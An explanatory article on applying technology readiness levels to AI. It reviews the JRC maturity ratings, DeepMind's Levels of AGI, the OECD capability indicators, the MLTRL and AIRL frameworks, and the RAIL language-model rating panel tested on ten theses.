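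They rated level 4 self-driving at TRL 4 to 7, which was hard to defend when they published it. They wrote that no commercial level 4 system existed because no legal framework supported one. On the next page they reported that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had been carrying the public without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. Their rule was to rate the best performer, so that service should have put level 4 at TRL 8 or 9. Instead they generalised across the industry and gave TRL 5 as the most common value.

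Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). California barred them from freeways on November 11 after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The TRL of 9 still applies, but only because level 4 automation means driving without a human within whatever conditions the developer chooses, and those conditions now include fewer roads than they did in October.

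Household robots have further to go. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated a robot that does many chores at TRL 1. In *π0.5* (April 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in their training data. This is a large advance, to around TRL 6 or 7, but the robots were prototypes and sometimes failed. A chatbot can reach a new user over the internet, whereas a robot or self-driving taxi has to be built and then cope with a particular home or street.

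### Did technologies with flat curves advance faster?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had suggested that technologies with flatter curves were more promising than those with a steep drop. Their 2022 list of technologies with flat curves contained recommender systems, image and sound generation, multi-modal models, facial recognition, transport scheduling, self-driving cars, and the logistics and inspection robots. Their list of those with steep curves contained expert systems, learning by demonstration, text recognition, home-cleaning robots and negotiation agents. They also described the 2020 curve for virtual assistants as steep. Machine translation was on neither list, although its curve also drops steeply.

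TRLs are ordinal, so we can't compare the average number of levels each group gained. Instead, we compare which technologies reached regular use at a level of generality previously confined to research. On the steep list, expert systems, learning by demonstration and virtual assistants did so for their main uses, but negotiation agents and home-cleaning robots did not. On the flat list, multi-modal models did, as did self-driving cars at level 4 of driving automation, but not at level 5. A funder following the rule would have been steered away from some of the fastest-moving technologies in the field.

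This is still a small test. Expert systems, assistants, learning by demonstration and multi-modal models all rose because of the same language models, so they count as roughly one observation. Cars and household robots are two more. Household robots fit the rule, cars partly fit it, and language models contradict it.

Language was an exception to the rule that a steep drop means researchers lack a fundamental idea, because the idea already existed. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3, as the latest major revolution in language processing. But they drew a separate chart for each application, so their charts couldn't show that one technique was about to improve several applications at once.

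### Did generality keep costing readiness?

In both editions, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expect readiness to fall as generality rises. This follows partly from their definitions, because the levels of generality are nested. A system that qualifies at a broad level also qualifies at every narrower one, so if assessors rate the best performer at each level, readiness can only stay the same or fall as generality increases.

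The definitions leave open whether developers must still give up breadth to get a working product. Developers of language systems mostly don't have to. The same model can translate a letter, fix a program and discuss a medical article, and companies often make a narrow product by giving a general model narrower instructions. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had noted one reason this could happen: research spending earns a better return when the result applies in many areas.

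AI systems are still less reliable when they take on a wider range of tasks. A model that attempts any freelance project fails at most of them, and a company that needs dependable results will usually restrict what the model does. The trade-off has barely changed for self-driving cars, since Waymo reached TRL 9 by limiting where its taxis go. It therefore weakened where one model could learn many tasks from text, but remained strong where each new setting needed physical testing.

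### What can be said in the authors' defence?

A TRL describes a technology's maturity at the time of the rating, so later progress doesn't show that the rating was wrong. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues admitted how unreliable forecasts were. They also warned that large companies can turn a new technique into a product in less than a year, as Google did when it built a language model into its search engine. They expected people to adopt new products faster than in the past, noting that electricity took 70 years to reach mass use and the internet took 20.

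The ratings rarely came with predicted dates. One exception was drones that do simple maintenance, such as cleaning wind turbines, which were rated TRL 7 and expected to reach TRL 9 within three to five years. That period runs until 2027.

Another defence is that wide use doesn't prove TRL 9 for everything a level covers, since a chatbot can have a billion users and still mistranslate poetry. This justifies keeping the lower ends of the ranges in the table, but not lowering them to the original ratings, because even on the strict reading these systems now work on real material in real conditions.

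The defence is weakest for the remarks about the future. Calling a goal "utopia" in the short or mid term was too pessimistic, and so was predicting no near-term breakthrough. The expectation that negotiation would take a long time has been right so far. So has the suggestion that multi-modal models might eventually bring progress on reasoning and common sense, though that progress came sooner than "longer-term" implied.

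### Later scales that separate breadth from performance

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They rate how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it covers. "Emerging" performance is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general version, which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

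A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, because it was competent at short essays and simple coding but weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. They rated Siri as Competent, but only as a narrow system.

Morris and colleagues' scale differs from TRLs most in how it treats use. They rate "potential, not deployment", so a system keeps its level even if the law forbids anyone to use it. This avoids the problem that bans on facial recognition caused for the JRC's ratings, but it also means that a high level doesn't show that the system has ever worked outside a test.

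Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of generality for AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as binary. A binary measure is coarser than the JRC's charts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the scale's percentiles need to be specified further, and that the laboratory that wrote it has no fixed procedure for revising it.

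In Google DeepMind's follow-up, Burnell and colleagues address the measurement problem by dividing cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose to test AI systems and a representative sample of adults on the same unpublished tasks. Each system's profile would show a separate score for each faculty, so a weakness in one would stay visible. They say the profile does not replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it, which is the kind of evidence a TRL records.

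The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took a similar approach for policymakers with its AI Capability Indicators. It released a trial version in June 2025, after what it says was five years' work with more than 50 experts. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) lists the nine abilities they cover, including language, problem solving, creativity, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Including the last two keeps progress in chatbots from hiding the slower progress of robots. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the JRC authors, wrote a chapter on testing AI capabilities for an earlier volume from the same project, *AI and the Future of Skills* (2021).

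The OECD has since matched the indicators to the requirements of different occupations. Office and administrative support jobs come closest to what AI can currently do, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

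## Does the scale fit systems that learn from data, and how has it been revised?

Héder objected that, in computing, a technology's surroundings can change while its TRL stays the same. The problem is worse for systems that learn from data, because slight changes in their surroundings can ruin their performance and developers also keep changing the systems themselves. Several groups have responded by rewriting the scale.

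### How a learned model loses its readiness

People who rely on a TRL assume that the technology will keep working as it has so far. Engineers write the rules of an ordinary program, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so it tends to do well on inputs that resemble them and can do badly on others. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

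Suppose a model recognises vehicles in 98% of clear photographs and 60% of foggy ones. It will get about 96% right in a field trial where 5% of the photographs are foggy, but only 79% on a coast where half are. The model is the same in both places, and the trial took place in real conditions, as TRL 7 requires.

Browne and Bailey (2025) make this objection about military systems in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. They argue that machines usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas it is hard to predict where a learned model will fail. A single field demonstration can therefore easily miss the model's weak points.

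Distribution shift can also develop after release. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that helps pathologists examine brain tissue. If the pathologists start sending it only the slides they find difficult, the mix of slides will differ from the one it learned from.

Retraining can also undermine a TRL rating. In conventional software, developers can often change one part without affecting the rest, but the parts of a learned system are so entangled that "changing anything changes everything", a principle Lavin and colleagues take from earlier work by Sculley and colleagues. If a model reached TRL 9 in January and the developers retrained it in June, its January record is weak evidence about the retrained model.

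Even if neither the world nor the model changed, a high TRL wouldn't show that the system is harmless, that its developers had a legal right to their data, or that users can tell a good output from a bad one. Browne and Bailey note that people have trusted military automation blindly in some cases and rejected its advice in others.

### Doesn't hardware need requalifying too?

Defenders of the scale can reply that these problems aren't unique to AI. In Mankins's example, a new engine doesn't take on the TRL of the launch vehicle it is added to. GAO's *Appendix VIII* applies TRLs both to new technologies and to "new applications of existing technologies". On this view, a vision system that has worked well in the desert never had a TRL for the jungle, and anyone who assumed it did misused the scale.

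The reply works when the change is obvious, because somebody has to notice that a new assessment is due. Engineers know when they are fitting an engine to a different vehicle, but often nobody knows which features of the surroundings affect a learned model's performance, and a decline can stay hidden. Lavin and colleagues describe a recycling app in which a model classifies a photograph of rubbish and the user then responds. If the model gets slightly worse, users may see little difference until an unusual photograph makes the whole app fail.

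The reply also leaves unclear how much retraining should trigger a new assessment. Defence assessments can take years, so a team that updates its model every month can't repeat one for each update, and the original scale has no rule for which updates are small enough not to need one. Even frequent requalification wouldn't resolve the questions about harm, legality and users.

### MLTRL: a scale that lets projects go backwards

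Alexander Lavin and Gregory Renard proposed readiness levels for machine learning in 2020. Lavin and a larger group, with members from NASA, universities and technology companies, expanded these into Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL). *Nature Communications* published the result as *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (2022). The group was responding to a practice it considered common in industry, in which teams adjust an existing model on their own data and release it without the engineering in between.

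| Level | Name | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | State an idea with a sound mathematical basis |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Test specific properties on sample or synthetic data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Support the research claims in simulations or on benchmarks |
| 3 | System development | Turn research code into a well-tested prototype |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Show that it works on real data from a possible application |
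| 5 | Capability | Make the model part of a larger process and begin the handover to product staff |
| 6 | Application development | Write product-quality code, test it against changes in the data and comply with regulations |
| 7 | Integration | Connect it to existing systems and test the flow of data |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Test the final version, for example by running it alongside live operations |
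| 9 | Deployment | Monitor the data and the model, and keep reviewing both |

MLTRL level numbers don't exactly match NASA's. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, equate MLTRL 4, the first level that requires real data, with TRL 5.

Each level ends in a review, where a panel either passes the project or lists the work still to do. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team, but by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Every review includes an ethics checklist, which the organisation writes for itself.

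The team records its progress on a TRL Card, a summary that stays with the project. Lavin and colleagues print the card for the brain-tissue program, which was then at level 4. According to the card, the model is over 97% accurate on the five main types of brain cancer. However, it needs images from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and a new imaging source would mean retraining the full model. Those two warnings are more useful to a hospital than the level number. The card is at least partly a mock-up, since it lists S. Wozniak and S. Jobs as product owner and reviewer.

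MLTRL differs most from NASA's scale in its "switchbacks", which return part of a project to an earlier level, where it must pass the requirements and reviews again. A switchback can happen because engineers discover a technical gap or because a review panel orders it, often for business reasons. Lavin and colleagues also build two switchbacks into the process, from level 4 to 2 and from level 9 to 4. After any change to a released system, the changed part returns to level 7 or earlier. This gives MLTRL a rule on retraining, which the original scale lacks, and the monitoring at level 9 is meant to catch changes in the system's surroundings.

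### Following a project through the levels

NASA's CAMS project, established in 2010, films the night sky with hundreds of security cameras. Scientists used to check by hand whether each streak of light was a meteor. In 2017 a team set out to train a model to do it, and Lavin and colleagues describe the work level by level.

At level 1 the team studied the footage and identified what else appeared in it, including planes, clouds and cats' eyes. At levels 2 and 3 they built a rough version of the whole system and improved it in short rounds. At level 4 they trained models on real footage, and a panel of researchers, engineers, scientists and product managers helped them deal with imbalanced data. At level 5 they opened a website where people could view the previous night's meteors and check the model's classifications.

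Comments from those users guided the work at level 6. At level 7 the team connected the model to the older camera system, much of which other organisations had built. At level 8 they tried a way of learning from a decade of unlabelled footage. It looked promising but needed more work, so they moved it back to level 7 while the rest of the project continued. At level 9 the team watches for changes in weather, smoke and cloud, and for unexpected local conditions, such as fireflies that the model mistakes for meteors at stations in Australia and New Zealand.

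The camera network has grown sixfold and discovered ten new meteor showers. Lavin and colleagues give MLTRL much of the credit and think the team would probably have missed some of its solutions without the reviews. Nobody can check this, because no comparable team did the same job without MLTRL. The project also began three years before Lavin and Renard published their levels, so some of its neat progression through them may be hindsight.

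Lavin and colleagues aptly compare MLTRL to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot". A conscientious team will benefit a good deal from it, but a team that wants to rush can write its own short ethics checklist and choose a lenient review panel.

### AIRL: minimum standards for military AI

MLTRL is mainly a guide for developers. Browne, Pike and Bailey wrote *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (2024) for the officials who decide whether a national security agency should use a system. They interviewed defence experts who, according to Vasquez and colleagues, considered the TRL an ineffective measure for AI. The framework's AI Readiness Level (AIRL) lets a system advance only if it meets a minimum standard in each of five dimensions.

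Browne and Bailey explain the dimensions in their later paper. Alignment means the system acts within its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement, so an armed drone must respect a no-strike zone. Justified confidence means people have good reason to trust the system, based on tests in varied and hostile conditions. Governance covers audits, control of model versions, monitoring after release and a way to shut the system down. Data readiness depends on whether the data suit the mission, so a drone trained on summer images would score poorly for a winter mission. Human readiness depends on whether operators have the training and procedures to use the system well and to intervene when it goes wrong.

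The five dimensions cover most of what the TRL leaves out, but the minimum is hard to set. Browne and Bailey say only that a programme would have to define a threshold for "aligned" enough, such as no violations in extensive testing. They would hold back a system that makes up facts in 10% of trials, but they don't say what rate would be acceptable. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that gives advice but not in one that controls a weapon. Their approach makes sense, but it means two agencies could give the same system different levels.

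They also allow a system to go into use with one criterion only partly met if the need is urgent and the decision-makers know about the shortfall.

In the 2024 paper, systems at TRL 9 can score as low as AIRL 1. Vasquez and colleagues describe these systems as commercially mature, but Browne and colleagues state in their abstract that they applied the framework to hypothetical systems. The result therefore illustrates how far the two scales can diverge, but it doesn't show how many real products would fail.

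### More scales, and a shortage of names

In *Reframing AI readiness*, Müller, Roth and Kreimeyer (2026) start from the problem the system is meant to solve. They argue that projects with mature technology often fail because the developers framed the problem badly or had poor data. Their scale has eleven levels. Vasquez and colleagues report that it requires a project to define its problem, audit its data and check its legal compliance before building begins.

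Medicine has had its own versions of the scale for some years. *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data*, a 2022 review, adapted one that Fleuren and colleagues had written for intensive care. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) introduces a nine-level scale for the written instructions that people give to language models. The names of the scales have also begun to overlap. A scale for companies adopting AI is also called the AI readiness level, and in August 2026 Vasquez and colleagues published the Unified AI Readiness Level (Unified AIRL), which is unrelated to the five military dimensions.

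### Unified AIRL and its automatic panel

The Unified AIRL combines the JRC's levels, MLTRL and a 2019 model of data readiness by Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues. Vasquez and colleagues designed it so that an assessor could rate a project from a written description alone. Outsiders can rarely use MLTRL this way, because they don't see a team's internal documents.

The assessor first assigns an evidence level from 1 to 9, based mainly on where the system has worked, as in the original scale. Plans don't count, and a project doesn't inherit the maturity of a ready-made model it uses. Level 9 requires monitoring as well as use, so a product that its makers launched but don't monitor stays at 8.

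The assessor then looks for weaknesses in six dimensions: the definition of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge and the choice and testing of the algorithm. A weakness in any of them caps the level at 6 or 4, depending on how serious it is. In a regulated field such as medicine, a system without a stated certificate can't go above 7. The final level is the lowest of these numbers:

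final level = min(evidence level, six dimension caps, regulatory cap)

RAIL, the accompanying classifier, uses a language model with separate instructions for each judgement. One instance sets the evidence level, and six others each examine one dimension without access to the others' answers. Ordinary program code then takes the lowest result. A final instance, the "chief expert", reviews the file and can lower the result but not raise it.

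For example, the evidence instance put a 2023 thesis on detecting tomatoes at level 5 because the author had tested the method on real data. The data-quality instance set a cap of 4 because the author admitted that the real validation images were unevenly divided between classes. No other cap was lower, so the final level was 4.

The example also shows that, under RAIL, applicants for funding would soon learn to leave out weaknesses. RAIL sets a cap only when the text mentions a weakness, and treats omission as neutral. If the author had left that sentence out, the thesis would have stayed at 5. Vasquez and colleagues have a sensible reason for the rule, since language models otherwise tend to invent faults that the text doesn't mention.

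### The test on ten theses

Vasquez and colleagues tried the system on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institute. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original TRL definitions, the JRC's version and the Unified AIRL, each in a single prompt.

| Method | Range of levels | Most common level |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single prompt | 4–6 | 4 (five theses) |
| JRC version, single prompt | 4–7 | 7 (six theses) |
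| Unified AIRL, single prompt | 3–5 | 5 (eight theses) |
| RAIL panel | 3–5 | 5 (six theses) |

The JRC version gave the highest ratings. One thesis got a 7, the level for a prototype in real use, because its program had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The model's output noted that one object was little evidence, but the rating stayed at 7. Vasquez and colleagues reasonably doubt that six out of ten student projects had reached that level.

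RAIL assigned the same level as the single-prompt Unified AIRL to eight theses and a level one lower to the other two. It took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for Unified AIRL. The chief expert never changed a result in the audited cases. For one thesis, the evidence instance misclassified a publicly available demonstration as a pilot with real users and proposed level 7. A cap then lowered the level to 4, so the final result was plausible even though one step behind it was doubtful.

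Vasquez and colleagues put less weight on a comparison with the original TRL. RAIL gave the same level as Mankins's definitions on five theses, a lower one on three and a higher one on two, and the two methods never differed by more than two levels. For these theses, RAIL's additions changed the level only modestly, but they supplied reasons and quotations that an assessor could check.

No human experts rated the theses, so the test can't show which method was right. It used one language model and one run, and a different model had already summarised the experiments. Vasquez and colleagues criticise earlier assistants for inheriting the biases of a single model, yet every member of their own panel was the same model with different instructions. Separate instructions may stop one judgement from influencing another, but they won't remove a mistake the model makes every time.

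An earlier assistant was tested against human experts. Betancourt and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about 2,500 examples to estimate ordinary TRLs through conversation. Vasquez and colleagues report that, on eight real prototypes, the assistant matched the experts exactly in four cases and came within one level in three more. This is a better kind of test than RAIL has had, but the sample is so small that the result is compatible with a true rate of exact matches anywhere between about 16% and 84%.

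Other automatic methods rate whole fields rather than projects. Jain and Kumar, for example, sorted 136 technology trends into three broad bands with 84.9% accuracy. Such ratings might help an investor choose a field, but not a project within it.

### Do the revised scales predict success any better?

To find out whether a revised scale works better than the original, someone would have to rate many AI projects on both, wait a few years, and see which ratings better separated the projects that worked from those that failed. None of the work on these scales includes such a comparison. Lavin and colleagues offer case studies of their own projects, Browne and colleagues rated imaginary systems, and Vasquez and colleagues had no outcomes to compare with their ratings.

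Lavin and colleagues cite good evidence that the problem is real. Roberts and colleagues reviewed studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19 and found that none of the models was fit for clinical use because of flawed methods or bias. Stricter reviews might have caught many of those faults early. But nobody has since rated the models to check whether MLTRL would have caught more of the faults than a careful assessment using ordinary TRLs.

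Medical researchers mostly use the adapted scales to describe their field. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, two reviewers rated each study independently and chose the lower level when in doubt. The paper treats the level as a measure of how close a technology is to routine use, independent of the study's scientific quality. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* reports six other features alongside the TRL, such as whether a system works in real time and whether anyone has tested it on data from another site. This seems better than combining everything into one number, because readers can see whether a low rating comes from the data, the testing or the law.

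There is little evidence that the original scale predicts project outcomes either, but GAO's 1999 study at least compared readiness levels with what happened to real projects.
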